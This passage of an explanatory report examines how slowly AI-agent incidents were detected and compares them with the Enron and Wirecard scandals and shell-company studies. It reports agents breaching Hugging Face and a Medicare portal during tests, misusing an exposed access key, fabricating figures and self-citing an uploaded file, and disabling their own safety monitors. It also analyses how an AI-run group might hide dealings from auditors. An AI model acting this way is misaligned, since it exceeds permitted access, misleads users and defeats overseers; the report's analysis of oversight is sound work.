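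The agency then took until 15 September to confirm the weakness and take the portal offline. A briefing for the minister on 18 September said there was no evidence of access to patient-level records, which is close to what OpenAI had written in its email. The agency was still checking its own logs against OpenAI's account. It may already have had independent grounds for saying so, but a minister who read both documents could easily have assumed they were two separate findings.

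OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. OpenAI had found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face prompted a search of its records. If another company had not noticed that unrelated attack, both OpenAI and Medicare might have missed the breach.

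### The dates side by side

The table also lists incidents with fewer available dates. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the tests went back to April. Google confirmed an incident involving its Gemini model four months after it happened. Meta also disclosed a breach during a security test, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026).

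The table also includes one of six further incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September, which Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes. A model answering a question about earnings in a California county used an exposed access key without permission. When it couldn't find the figures, it made some up and attributed them to the source it had been asked to use.

| Incident | Agent acted | Developer knew | Who found it | From which record | Affected party or public told |
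|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face found the attack, OpenAI the link to itself | Hugging Face's logs and credentials in the agents' stored files | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July; OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |
| OpenAI at the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI | Records of past tests and training runs | Agency on 10 September, public in late September |
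| OpenAI and the exposed key | Unknown | 25 May | OpenAI | Unknown | Public in mid-September; key's owner unknown |
| OpenAI and New South Wales | Around the start of October | Unknown | OpenAI | Apparently live monitoring | State government within 48 hours |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Public on 30 July |
| Google's Gemini | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Google confirmed it in September |
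| Meta and one organisation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Public in August |

For Anthropic and Google, the public dates show only the total time from action to disclosure, up to about four months in each case. That total includes both the time the developer took to find out and the time it then took to tell anyone, which can be very different. OpenAI knew about the exposed key on 25 May and kept it from the public for about sixteen weeks, so a reader who looked only at the disclosure date would greatly overestimate how long detection took.

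In another of the six incidents, a model had correctly worked out which lakes were larger than a certain size, but the user had asked for a source from the web. The model uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. The overseer of a group of companies could similarly mistake the AI's own market report or price list for an independent record if she did not check who had published it.

### Missing, unread and anonymous records

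The delays had different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes the record did not exist. An agent's history was lost when its environment restarted, and there was no record of its exchanges on outside services unless someone had captured them. More storage helps with the lost history, but OpenAI would need the outside services' cooperation to get records of the exchanges.

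More often the record existed but nobody read it in time. OpenAI's files held a record of the Medicare breach for up to eight weeks before anyone there documented it. OpenAI had mostly used its automated monitors of model reasoning on internal coding work, so they did not cover the research tests in which the Hugging Face attack began. The alert of 27 June is harder to classify, because people read it and even found the message board but did not act on what they found. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the same pattern of missed signals and inaction.

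Even occasional random checks might have helped. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If the number was 40,000, the 1,200 agents on the message board were 3% of them, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one from that group. Anyone reading such a transcript would probably have noticed the board, since one agent wrote when it found the board, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

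The transcripts were hard to read because they often ran to many millions of tokens, or pieces of words, and a person needs about 50 hours to read one million. A sample would also have worked less well early on. When only about 50 agents had found the board, 100 transcripts drawn at random from the 40,000 would have had about a 12% chance of including one from those agents.

In the third kind of failure, the victim has a good record but cannot tie it to a developer. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face read its logs because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own hardware, to rebuild a timeline of around 17,600 events. The company knew that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused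 by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it.

Hugging Face and OpenAI traced the attack to its source by comparing records they had not previously shared with each other. Hugging Face had the hostname of an OpenAI server in its evidence but apparently did not recognise it as OpenAI's. OpenAI had the stolen credentials but could not tell from them alone that they came from the attack. If OpenAI had not raised the matter, Hugging Face might have gone on investigating an unidentified attacker, because the companies had no routine way to combine their records.

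### What the developers changed

OpenAI has published the most detailed changes. It is extending automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions to training and tests, and it aims to cover every use in which a model has tools. It wants to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a page is a false alarm. It is also building tools to shut down whole groups of tests at once and specifying who can order a pause.

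OpenAI claims that its present monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this claim knowing what to look for, and a day is much less notice than it had from the June alert. So the rule about pausing may matter more than the better monitors. The rule puts the burden on staff to show that the activity is harmless, whereas in June the test kept running while the activity's significance was unclear.

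A rule like this interrupts a lot of trading if false alarms are common. In the forty-company example, about 100 of the 118 weekly alarms were false. If each of those stopped a company's payments for half an hour, the companies would together lose about 50 hours of trading a week, and their overseers would be under pressure to clear alarms without looking closely.

The monitors also need protection. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that agents switched off or removed monitoring in two internal coding jobs in October.

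Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and gets an alarm if they use the internet in ways they should not. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, he said this monitoring allowed OpenAI to warn the New South Wales government of a later breach within 48 hours. That would be much faster than the twelve weeks in the Medicare case, though it is one incident and the figure comes from OpenAI. The company also promised to notify affected organisations before it fully understands what happened, which shortens the wait after a breach is detected but not the time taken to detect it.

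OpenAI is still searching its old records. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the company had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. The search covers about 50 petabytes of data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that it goes back to November 2025. Information Age puts its cost at more than $500,000 a day, or over $50 million if it lasts 100 days. This is a monitoring cost in Jensen and Meckling's sense, and much of it pays for reading records that nobody read when they were created.

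Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites. The strength of this evidence depends on how many real breaches the search would have caught. METR's automated search for disguised actions missed several cases that METR found by other means. A developer could measure how well its search works by planting known examples among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. Meta said it was investigating its own incident, which it blamed on a misconfiguration.

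### What the table leaves out

An intrusion is easier to notice than a bad business deal, because it can set off security tools at both ends and the victim usually wants it to stop. The freight broker's $40,000 payment to the kitchenware importer looks ordinary, so it would not set off those tools, and neither company would object because the group controls both. Business deals are easier to oversee in some ways, since banks keep records of payments and companies close their books regularly. But the nine days in the Hugging Face case don't show how long a disguised loan would stay hidden.

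The tests were also unusual because OpenAI had removed safeguards and given the agents long periods to work on hard, sometimes impossible tasks. In preliminary experiments with its normal product setup, OpenAI found the models far less likely to attack systems outside the test. A developer's trading agents would presumably run with more safeguards, but they would also have permission to contact outsiders and spend money. A monitor that raises an alarm at any unexpected internet activity would be of little use for agents whose job is to deal with strangers.

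Finally, the table omits incidents that nobody has detected, which have the longest lags, so an average of the known lags would be too short. Outsiders could estimate how many cases are missing if OpenAI published which organisations had noticed an intrusion themselves and which of those cases its own search had found independently. For example, if 20 organisations had noticed an intrusion and the search had found 15 of those cases, that would suggest the search catches about three quarters of all cases. The true share would probably be lower, because intrusions that victims notice are likely to be easier for OpenAI to find too.

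## Enron and Wirecard: what boards and auditors did not see

No public case shows an AI agent disguising a loan between companies it runs, so the evidence on how long such dealings can stay hidden comes from cases involving people. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after moving debts and losses into partnerships that its own employees ran. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, when €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in trust turned out to be missing. Each company had a board, and a large audit firm had approved its accounts for years.

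### Ten million dollars of sales in a circle

Consolidation means adding up the accounts of companies under common control and removing the dealings between them. Accountants remove these dealings because a group cannot earn money by selling to itself.

Suppose three of the forty companies sell each other the same $10 million service. The freight broker sells it to the kitchenware importer, the importer sells it to a marketing firm, and the marketing firm sells it back to the broker. Each company reports $10 million of revenue and $10 million of costs. Their revenues add up to $30 million, although nobody outside the circle has bought anything. An accountant who knows that all three are under common control removes the three sales and the three matching purchases, which reduces both total revenue and total costs to zero.

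Bank statements alone would not reveal the problem. The same $10 million in cash can fund all three payments and end up where it started, so the banks would truthfully confirm every one. Correcting the problem requires a complete list of the companies under common control.

| Companies the accountant knows to be linked | Sales she removes | Revenue that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $30 million |
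| Broker and importer | $10 million | $10 million in the group's accounts and $10 million in the marketing firm's |
| All three | $30 million | None |

When the marketing firm is missing from the list, the group reports $10 million of revenue from what looks like an outside customer. Listing more companies does not help if one is still missing. In a circle of forty companies with one unlisted, the accountant removes 38 of the 40 sales, but the group still reports the same $10 million.

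The unlisted company can also create a profit. If the marketing firm pays the importer $11 million for the service and sells it to the broker for $10 million, the group shows a profit of $1 million. The marketing firm's matching loss does not appear in the group's accounts. The firm needs $1 million to keep going, which the group's own lender could supply under another name.

### Chewco: a missing company in Enron's accounts

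Enron had many entities in which it could put a loss. According to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*, congressional tax investigators described 3,500 entities that Enron had formed, 441 of them in the Cayman Islands. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) says that in October 2000 managers told the board's finance committee that Enron had $60 billion in assets. About $27 billion of that was in affiliates that Enron did not consolidate.

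After Enron's losses became public, three of its directors investigated the most damaging of these arrangements. Their *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) explains the accounting rule that Enron relied on. A company could leave a special purpose entity, which is set up for a particular transaction, out of its consolidated accounts if an independent owner controlled the entity, invested an amount equal to at least 3% of the entity's assets, and kept that money at risk.

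In November 1997 Enron wanted to buy out the California public employees' pension fund, its partner in an investment partnership called JEDI. Without a new independent partner, Enron would have to put JEDI's debt on its own balance sheet, so it helped form a company called Chewco to take the pension fund's place. Chewco's manager was Michael Kopper, an Enron employee who reported to the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow.

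Chewco needed about $383 million. Barclays, a British bank, lent it $240 million with a guarantee from Enron, and JEDI advanced $132 million. The remaining $11.5 million was supposed to be the independent 3%. But Barclays had supplied $11.4 million of that too, under documents that let the bank call the money a loan while Enron called it equity. Barclays also demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, and JEDI wired the money. That left at most $4.9 million at risk, or about 1.3%.

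Enron's board approved the loan guarantee in a conference call without learning who had supplied the equity. Powers and colleagues found no evidence that any director except Jeffrey Skilling, then Enron's president, knew of Kopper's role. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, reviewed the deal in 1997. Andersen's chief executive later testified that the firm had known that $11.4 million came from a large financial institution but not that Barclays held cash as security. Yet Andersen's working papers show that it knew of the $16.6 million payment from JEDI to Chewco that funded the security, and that it had traced cash payments to JEDI's records.

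In late October 2001, after press reports, Enron's board asked for a briefing on Chewco. Enron's accountants and lawyers then went through the documents, found the security arrangement and showed it to Andersen. Enron and Andersen both concluded that Enron should have consolidated Chewco and JEDI from the start. The problem had gone undetected for almost four years, although Enron could have reviewed the documents at any time without an outsider's cooperation.

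The correction added between $561 million and $711 million to Enron's reported debt for each year from 1997 to 2000. This and a smaller correction for another partnership removed $508 million, or about 19%, of the $2.68 billion in profit Enron had reported for those years.

Chewco also shows how a related party can stay off a list. Fastow had first proposed to run it himself, but lawyers told him that Enron would then have to disclose his role to shareholders. Kopper was too junior for that rule to apply. Kopper later transferred his interest in Chewco's limited partner to William Dodson. By the time of the investigation, it was common knowledge among Enron's finance staff that the two men were domestic partners, but a list based on job titles and shareholdings would not have shown the connection.

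Labels also helped to hide what payments were for. When Enron bought Chewco out in March 2001, the contract described $5.7 million as "breakage costs". Powers and colleagues found some evidence that the parties chose this vague term because Andersen was less likely to notice it. The words "advisory services" could likewise hide the purpose of the freight broker's $40,000 payment.

### The conflict that Enron's board approved

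The board did know about Fastow's next partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2. It approved LJM1 in June 1999 in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a stock split and a new corporate jet. The arrangement let Fastow, Enron's finance chief, manage and invest in a business that traded with Enron, so he had an interest on both sides of every deal between the two.

Directors expected several safeguards to protect Enron. The chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer would review every transaction, and board committees would review them again each year. Andersen would be involved, and Enron's business units would bargain hard because their own results were at stake. In October 2000 Fastow told the finance committee that Skilling approved every deal too.

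These safeguards were weaker than they sounded. The accounting chief saw his job mainly as checking that the right people had signed, and the risk chief looked mainly at Enron's risk. Neither had a procedure for finding all the LJM deals. Skilling later testified that nobody had required him to approve them. In at least 13 deals with LJM2, Enron's negotiators reported to Fastow, directly or indirectly.

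The committee reviews had the same gap. In February 2000 the audit committee got one sheet listing eight of the ten transactions, each with a name, a rough value and a description of ten words or fewer. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the committee spent 15 to 30 minutes on the list and never asked for the approval forms, which were usually a few pages long. The next year's list left out the deals in which Enron had bought assets back from LJM. Enron had sold seven assets to the partnerships near the end of two quarters in 1999 and bought five of them back after the quarters closed. A director who saw the sales and repurchases together would have had good reason to ask whether the sales were real.

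Some of the most useful evidence was held by the LJM partnerships, the other party to Enron's deals. In May 2000 Fastow told the finance committee that LJM2 expected an annual return of about 18%. In October he gave LJM's investors a far higher figure, which Powers and colleagues put at 51% and the Senate investigators at 69%. One director received LJM2's sales document in the post but threw it away unread. The document named Kopper and another Enron employee as principals and advertised their access to inside information.

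The board also failed to find out what Fastow earned from LJM. In October 2000 the finance committee asked for a review of this pay. The chairman of the compensation committee twice asked an Enron official about executives' outside income, without naming Fastow, and then did not pursue it. A year later, after a newspaper article, he and another director called Fastow. Fastow told them he had received $45 million, and the chairman wrote "incredible" in his notes.

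### Enron's hedges and the argument over who knew

LJM2 also helped set up four entities called the Raptors, which had a much larger effect on Enron's profits. They promised to compensate Enron if its investments lost value. A real hedge needs an outsider who can afford the loss, but the Raptors' main assets were Enron's own shares and rights to receive more of them. Like the marketing firm in the circular example, they held a loss that Enron would otherwise have had to report. In the second half of 2000, they accounted for $532 million of Enron's $650 million in pre-tax earnings.

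When Enron's shares and its investments fell together, two of the Raptors could no longer pay what they owed. A daily report to the accounting and risk chiefs showed the shortfall, which had reached about $175 million by the time the committees met in February 2001. Apparently neither man told the committees. In March Enron moved more than $800 million of rights to its own shares into the Raptors to avoid reporting a loss, apparently without telling the board. Enron closed the Raptors in September. On 16 October 2001 it announced a $544 million charge against earnings and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity.

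Enron's directors argued that they were not to blame for problems that managers and auditors had concealed. This defence is fair for Chewco, the repurchases and the March rescue, but weaker for LJM, because the directors knew of the conflict and had made their own reviews a condition of accepting it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also points to warnings that the directors received. Andersen told the audit committee in February 1999 that some of Enron's accounting practices "push limits". Two years later, a list for the committees mentioned "Raptors I, II, III, IV". The directors insist that they knew of only three, but nobody seems to have asked about the extra one.

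Andersen had also kept its strongest doubts to itself. On 5 February 2001, 14 of its partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and they talked about Fastow's conflict of interest and his earnings from LJM. A week later, two Andersen partners met the audit committee. One reported no material weaknesses, and there is no record that either mentioned the concerns. Directors have a legal duty to monitor the company, but the auditors Enron's directors paid to find problems did not tell them about these.

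In 2003, American standard-setters replaced the 3% test with Interpretation No. 46, which generally required a company to consolidate such an entity if the company would bear most of the entity's expected losses or receive most of its expected gains. A 2009 amendment instead required consolidation by the company that directs the entity's most important activities and has a potentially significant share of its losses or gains. Under the international standard, IFRS 10, a company must similarly consolidate another if it has power over the other company, is exposed to its results and can use that power to affect them.

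These tests would make it harder for a developer to leave a company out of its accounts just because someone else owns the shares, if the developer's AI runs the company and the developer bears its losses. But an accountant can apply the tests only if she knows about the guarantees, side letters and instructions that create the control. In Chewco's case, accountants would still have needed to see the documents about the security.

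### Wirecard's money in other people's accounts

Wirecard processed card payments for merchants. It said that in countries where it had no licence, partner companies did the processing and owed it commissions. This was its third-party acquiring business. Wirecard said that trustees held much of the money from this business for it in escrow accounts. So an auditor checking the revenue had to look beyond Wirecard to the partners, merchants, trustees and banks.

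Three partners contributed most of Wirecard's operating profit from 2016 to 2018, according to FinTech Futures' *KPMG’s Wirecard audit fails to verify payments processing profits*. The Financial Times had reported that some of the customers behind one partner's business no longer existed or denied any relationship with Wirecard.

The audit firm EY approved Wirecard's accounts up to 2018. Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) listed contracts, statements, invoices and balance confirmations from the partners and trustees as evidence for the company's revenue. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY had relied for several years on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard, without asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money. All these documents could agree with one another and still be false, and only the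 bank could confirm that it held the cash.

In October 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board, which oversees the managers in a German company, hired KPMG, another audit firm, to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) describes almost six months of work, including interviews with business partners in Dubai and the Philippines. For 2016 to 2018, KPMG did not get the transaction data, the partners' contracts with merchants, or the statements and bank confirmations for the trust accounts. Wirecard had no databases of its own for at least 2016 and 2017, so KPMG needed the partners' cooperation. Two partners agreed to help only late in the investigation.

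Accounting Today's *Wirecard says KPMG could not review all data for audit* reports that KPMG could not check €1 billion of revenue. ZDNet's *Auditor warned Wirecard KPMG report needed ‘context’ ahead of accounts scandal* cites a Financial Times report that EY had seen a draft of KPMG's report and drawn a starker conclusion, warning Wirecard that, on paper, KPMG could not account for about half of the company's revenue or any of its operating profit. Geoffrey Smith reported on Investing.com that Wirecard's management also failed to give KPMG a declaration that its information was complete.

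Early on 28 April 2020, the day after KPMG finished, Wirecard told investors something different. It announced in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) that the audit had found no "incriminating evidence" of false accounts and nothing that required a change to them. An audit that finds no proof of fraud may also have found no proof that the business was real.

Missing records can be evidence that a business is a sham. Suppose a director thinks there is a 10% chance of this. She also thinks an honest company has a 5% chance of failing to produce original bank records within six months, and a dishonest one a 90% chance. If the records do not arrive, the chance of a sham rises to about 67%. Wirecard said that outsiders controlled the data. If the director accepts this and raises an honest company's chance of failing to produce the records to 30%, the chance of a sham is still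 25%, which is high enough to justify asking the banks before approving another year's accounts.

By June 2020, Wirecard was claiming that €1.9 billion lay in two banks in the Philippines, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands. When its auditor, EY, asked the banks directly to confirm this, they replied that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents claiming otherwise were false. According to the *Fast Track Peer Review Report* by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, Wirecard announced on 22 June that the money was missing. It filed for insolvency three days later.

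The banks' replies showed that they did not hold the money but did not explain what had happened. Wirecard's insolvency administrator concluded that the third-party business had not existed. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, maintained at his trial that the business was real and that others had diverted the proceeds.

| | Chewco | LJM and the Raptors | Wirecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the board learned | The loan guarantee, but not who supplied the equity | Fastow's conflict and incomplete lists of deals | In April 2020, that KPMG could not verify the revenue |
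| What the auditor had | Part of the money trail | Detailed knowledge of the structures | Confirmations from trustees and partners |
| What was missing | Knowledge of the bank's cash security | For the board, a full list of deals and Fastow's earnings | A direct answer from the banks |
| What exposed it | A search of Enron's documents after press reports | Falling share prices, then press reports | Replies from the banks, after press reports |

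### What the auditing standards ask

Auditors in many countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). Andersen worked under American standards, and the current ISA on group audits was issued after both collapses. Comparing the two cases with the ISAs therefore shows what auditors would have to do today, not which rules Andersen or EY broke.

ISA 550, the auditing standard on related parties, requires auditors to ask managers to name the company's related parties and describe its dealings with them. Auditors also look for others while reading bank confirmations, minutes and contracts. If they find one that the managers left out, they ask the managers to identify every transaction with it and explain why the company's controls missed it. For significant related-party deals outside the normal course of business, auditors inspect the contracts and consider whether the deals make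 commercial sense. The managers also sign a statement that they have disclosed all the related parties they know of.

The auditor therefore relies on management's list of related parties at the start of the audit and on management's signed confirmation at the end. ISA 550 warns auditors that managers may conceal a relationship or not know of it, but an unlisted party is hard to find if nothing in the company's papers points to it. It may be more useful to ask whether a transaction makes commercial sense. In December 1998 Enron paid Chewco $400,000, which people variously called a restructuring fee, an amendment fee and a nuisance fee. Nobody Powers and colleagues interviewed could explain why it was paid. An auditor could have asked about that payment without knowing who owned Chewco.

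ISA 505 covers external confirmations, which are written replies that third parties send to the auditor without going through management. The auditor chooses whom to ask, then writes and sends the request. If managers object to a request, the auditor asks why and looks for other evidence. If a reply seems unreliable, perhaps because it arrived through someone else, the auditor investigates further. ISA 505 does not itself require auditors to write to every bank, because a companion standard leaves them to consider when confirmations are necessary.

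This procedure relies less on truthful managers and more on an honest, well-informed counterparty. Wirecard's trustee would have been the wrong person to ask even if its letters had gone straight to EY. The auditor also has to find the bank's address independently, since a false letter can carry a false telephone number. In Chewco's case, Barclays could have told an auditor about its security, but only if the auditor knew that the two small companies that borrowed the "equity" mattered to Enron.

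Under ISA 600, one auditor is responsible for auditing the accounts of the whole group. The revised version applies to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2023. The group auditor decides which companies to examine based on risk, directs and reviews the work of local auditors, and checks whether the consolidated accounts include every company they should. If someone restricts access to people or records, the group auditor has to overcome the restriction or consider how it affects the audit opinion.

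These duties would matter in a case like Wirecard's. According to KPMG's summary of the Financial Times' allegations, one partner's revenue ran through subsidiaries in Dubai and Ireland whose accounts neither the group auditor nor its network had audited. But a group auditor will not send anyone to a company she does not know is part of the group. Applying ISA 600 therefore requires the same complete list as the circular-sales example, and ISA 550 is one of the main ways to get it.

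### How far the comparison holds for an AI

A developer could start with better records than Enron's investigators had. Fastow and Kopper declined to answer most of their questions, and the investigators could not get the partnerships' files. The committee's lawyers reviewed more than 430,000 pages and interviewed more than 65 people, but Powers and colleagues could not tell whether carelessness or self-interest explained Chewco's missing equity. If one AI runs both the importer and the marketing firm, the developer's systems would hold the instructions and messages for both companies, as long as the developer keeps them.

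The developer could also draw up much of the list of related parties without asking the AI. It could record every company registration, bank login and signing key that its agents use, and treat each company it finds this way as part of the group. Software could then consolidate the accounts every night instead of every quarter. Circular sales among companies on the list might last a day, compared with almost four years for Chewco.

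Such a list can still miss companies. The AI might pay a human contractor to form a company, as Kopper put Dodson's name in place of his own, and then deal with that company by email like any other customer. Public ownership registers might reveal the link, but only if the contractor had filed accurate information. The overseers could also look for customers that buy from the group about as much as they sell to it and have little other business. This test would flag the marketing firm, but the AI could avoid detection by giving the firm some real customers or spreading the sales over several firms.

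The AI would also be on both sides of far more deals than Fastow was. Enron made a little over twenty deals with the LJM partnerships in two years. If 3,000 of the forty companies' 10,000 weekly transactions are with each other, the AI would be in Fastow's position in 3,000 deals a week. Enron's audit committee spent two to four minutes on each deal in its first review. Reading 3,000 deals at two minutes each would take 100 hours, and that pace was too fast for the committee to notice that two transactions were missing from a list of eight. Forty companies can also form 780 trading pairs, so overseers could not learn what normal dealings look like for each pair the way they might for a single supplier.

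Enron and Wirecard involved intent, at least in part. Fastow made tens of millions of dollars from the partnerships and pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2004. An AI's circular sales might involve no deception. Three subagents told to raise their own companies' revenue might each sell to the next company and record every sale under the buyer's real name. A matching program would find these sales easily, so Enron and Wirecard probably make honest errors look harder to detect than they are. They may be a better guide to an AI that does try to hide its dealings, although two famous failures are little evidence of how often ordinary audits succeed.

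People who take part in dubious deals also sometimes object. Enron's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, has said he complained to Skilling in March 2000 about having to negotiate against Fastow, his own boss. Sherron Watkins, another Enron employee, wrote to the chairman in August 2001 to warn of improper accounting. The Financial Times published whistleblowers' allegations about Wirecard, which led to KPMG's investigation of the company. The warnings inside Enron did not stop the deals, but press reports eventually made both boards look more closely. In an AI-run group, the agents for the importer and the marketing firm may be copies of one model with the same instructions, and a developer cannot count on either to report the other. The banks might be the only outsiders to the circular sales, and they would see three ordinary payments.

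## Finding the owner of a company: the shell-company experiment and public registers

The accountant in the circular-sales example could remove the false revenue only if she knew that the marketing firm belonged to the group. If the AI has left the firm off its list, the obvious way to find the connection is to look up the firm's beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it, perhaps through other companies. Official records often omit this person or give the name the company supplied, without verification.

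### What registers and banks record

A company register shows that a company exists, and usually who its directors and shareholders are. But a shareholder can be another company, or a nominee who lends their name to the person in control. The World Bank's *Signatures for Sale* (2022) describes nominees as agents of the people who control shell companies, which are companies with no real business of their own. A beneficial-ownership register should name the human behind such arrangements. Banks keep a third record, because international standards require them to identify the owners of any company that opens an account (Allred, Findley and colleagues, *Anonymous shell companies*, 2017).

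| | Company register | Beneficial-ownership register | Bank's customer file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Name, address, directors, often shareholders | Humans who own or control the company | Identity documents of owners and of people who can use the account |
| Who may consult it | In many countries, anyone | Authorities, often banks, sometimes the public | The bank, its supervisors, and police with legal authority |
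| Who verifies it | Often nobody | In some countries the registrar, in others nobody | The bank |

Weak verification has been a problem even where registers are open. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, point out that British law required owners to declare themselves but not to prove who they were. One entry named a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". In November 2025 Britain began requiring directors and registered owners to verify their identities. That should keep out invented people, but a company can still register a real person who passes the identity check and isn't its actual owner.

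### An experiment with 7,466 requests

Corporate service providers form many companies on behalf of customers and file the paperwork. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects these providers to identify their customers. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether they do in *Global Shell Games*. Posing as 21 invented consultants, the researchers emailed 3,773 providers in 182 countries, making 7,466 approaches in all, mostly in 2011 and 2012. Each consultant asked for a company and some confidentiality. The researchers randomly assigned 12 versions of the request so that they could attribute differences in the replies to differences in the request.

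Of the replies, 48% contained no request for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of an official photo document. That figure includes the 22% that contained no request for any identity document. The other 52% includes refusals as well as requests for proper identification. Going by the totals that Findley and his co-authors gave in 2022, about a quarter of the replies contained requests for certified documents, and slightly more were refusals.

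Allred and colleagues were surprised to find that replies from tax havens fell short of the full identification standard less often (35.5%) than replies from the OECD's mostly rich member countries (51.2%) or from developing countries (55.6%). In the separate American sample, only 10 of 1,722 providers asked for certified documents, although more than three quarters of the emails in that sample got no answer. FATF's grades for national rules on beneficial ownership explained less than 4% of the variation in what providers did, so an auditor should not be much reassured that a company comes from a country with a good grade.

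Some versions of the request contained warning signs. In one, the customer came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. In another, he had links to places and activities that international guidance associates with terrorist financing. In a third, he offered to pay extra for confidentiality. Zimmerman, in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, gives the results for the international sample as shares of all approaches.

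| Version of the request | No reply | Refused | Asked for no identity document | Asked for weaker identification | Asked for certified identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9% | 11.1% | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% |
| Terrorist-financing risk | 58.1% | 10.1% | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% |
| Offer of extra payment | 49.9% | 12.3% | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% |

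Signs of corruption risk led some providers to ignore the request, but those that replied were no more careful than usual. Among them, 34% asked the ordinary customer for certified documents and 33% asked the corruption-risk customer. Findley and colleagues conclude that providers were remarkably insensitive to risk, and even less likely to demand certified documents from the corruption-risk customer. The drop in the table comes almost entirely from the larger number of providers that did not reply to that customer.

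Telling providers about the rules did not help much either. Allred and colleagues found no significant rise in full compliance across their whole sample when the customer mentioned the international standard, possible penalties or how reputable businesses should behave. In tax havens, mentioning penalties reduced the share of providers asking for certified documents from about 40% to 24%. Supervision looks more promising. Findley and colleagues report that providers in several countries that regulate them had nearly perfect records, though those countries may differ in other ways.

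These checks would be especially useful to someone overseeing an AI. An AI has no passport, so a provider that requires a certified passport brings a human into the transaction. That person can answer questions later, and the provider keeps a copy of the document outside the group's control. A provider that never asked for identification has no record to hand over, even under a court order. One provider told the researchers that "no information is taken, so none can be given".

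The experiment is a limited guide to the forty companies. The researchers found most providers through web searches and recorded what they asked for by email, but did not go on to form the companies. In an earlier study, one of the researchers followed 45 providers through to the last step, and none changed its requirements. Neither study shows what share of existing companies is untraceable, and neither included an AI customer.

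### The repeat ten years later, and the banks

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. The share of approaches that led to an offer with no identity check rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that met the full standard fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. However, refusals also rose, from 10.5% to 14.5%. Findley and colleagues treat the comparison as tentative because they had searched for providers more thoroughly the second time and the industry had changed. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that a decade of new rules had brought a clear improvement.

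Even an untraceable company normally needs a bank account to do much business, so a bank may catch what the provider missed. In a companion experiment, described in *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed shell companies with different risk profiles and used them to ask the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reported early results as showing that banks ignored the risks posed by customers. The published article, *Banking Bad?* (2025), is slightly more favorable to the banks. They did respond to risks linked to a customer's country and were not easily swayed by the prospect of more revenue, but the effects were small.

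A bank's check also has a narrower purpose than the overseers might like, because the bank wants to know whether its customer is a criminal or is hiding one. If the developer's AI ran a legal company whose owner had a clean record and a valid passport, the bank would have no reason to refuse the account or to wonder whether the company's sales to the freight broker were real.

### The law in late 2026

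Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021. It required most small companies in the United States to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The database was never public, but law-enforcement agencies could use it, and so could banks with their customers' consent.

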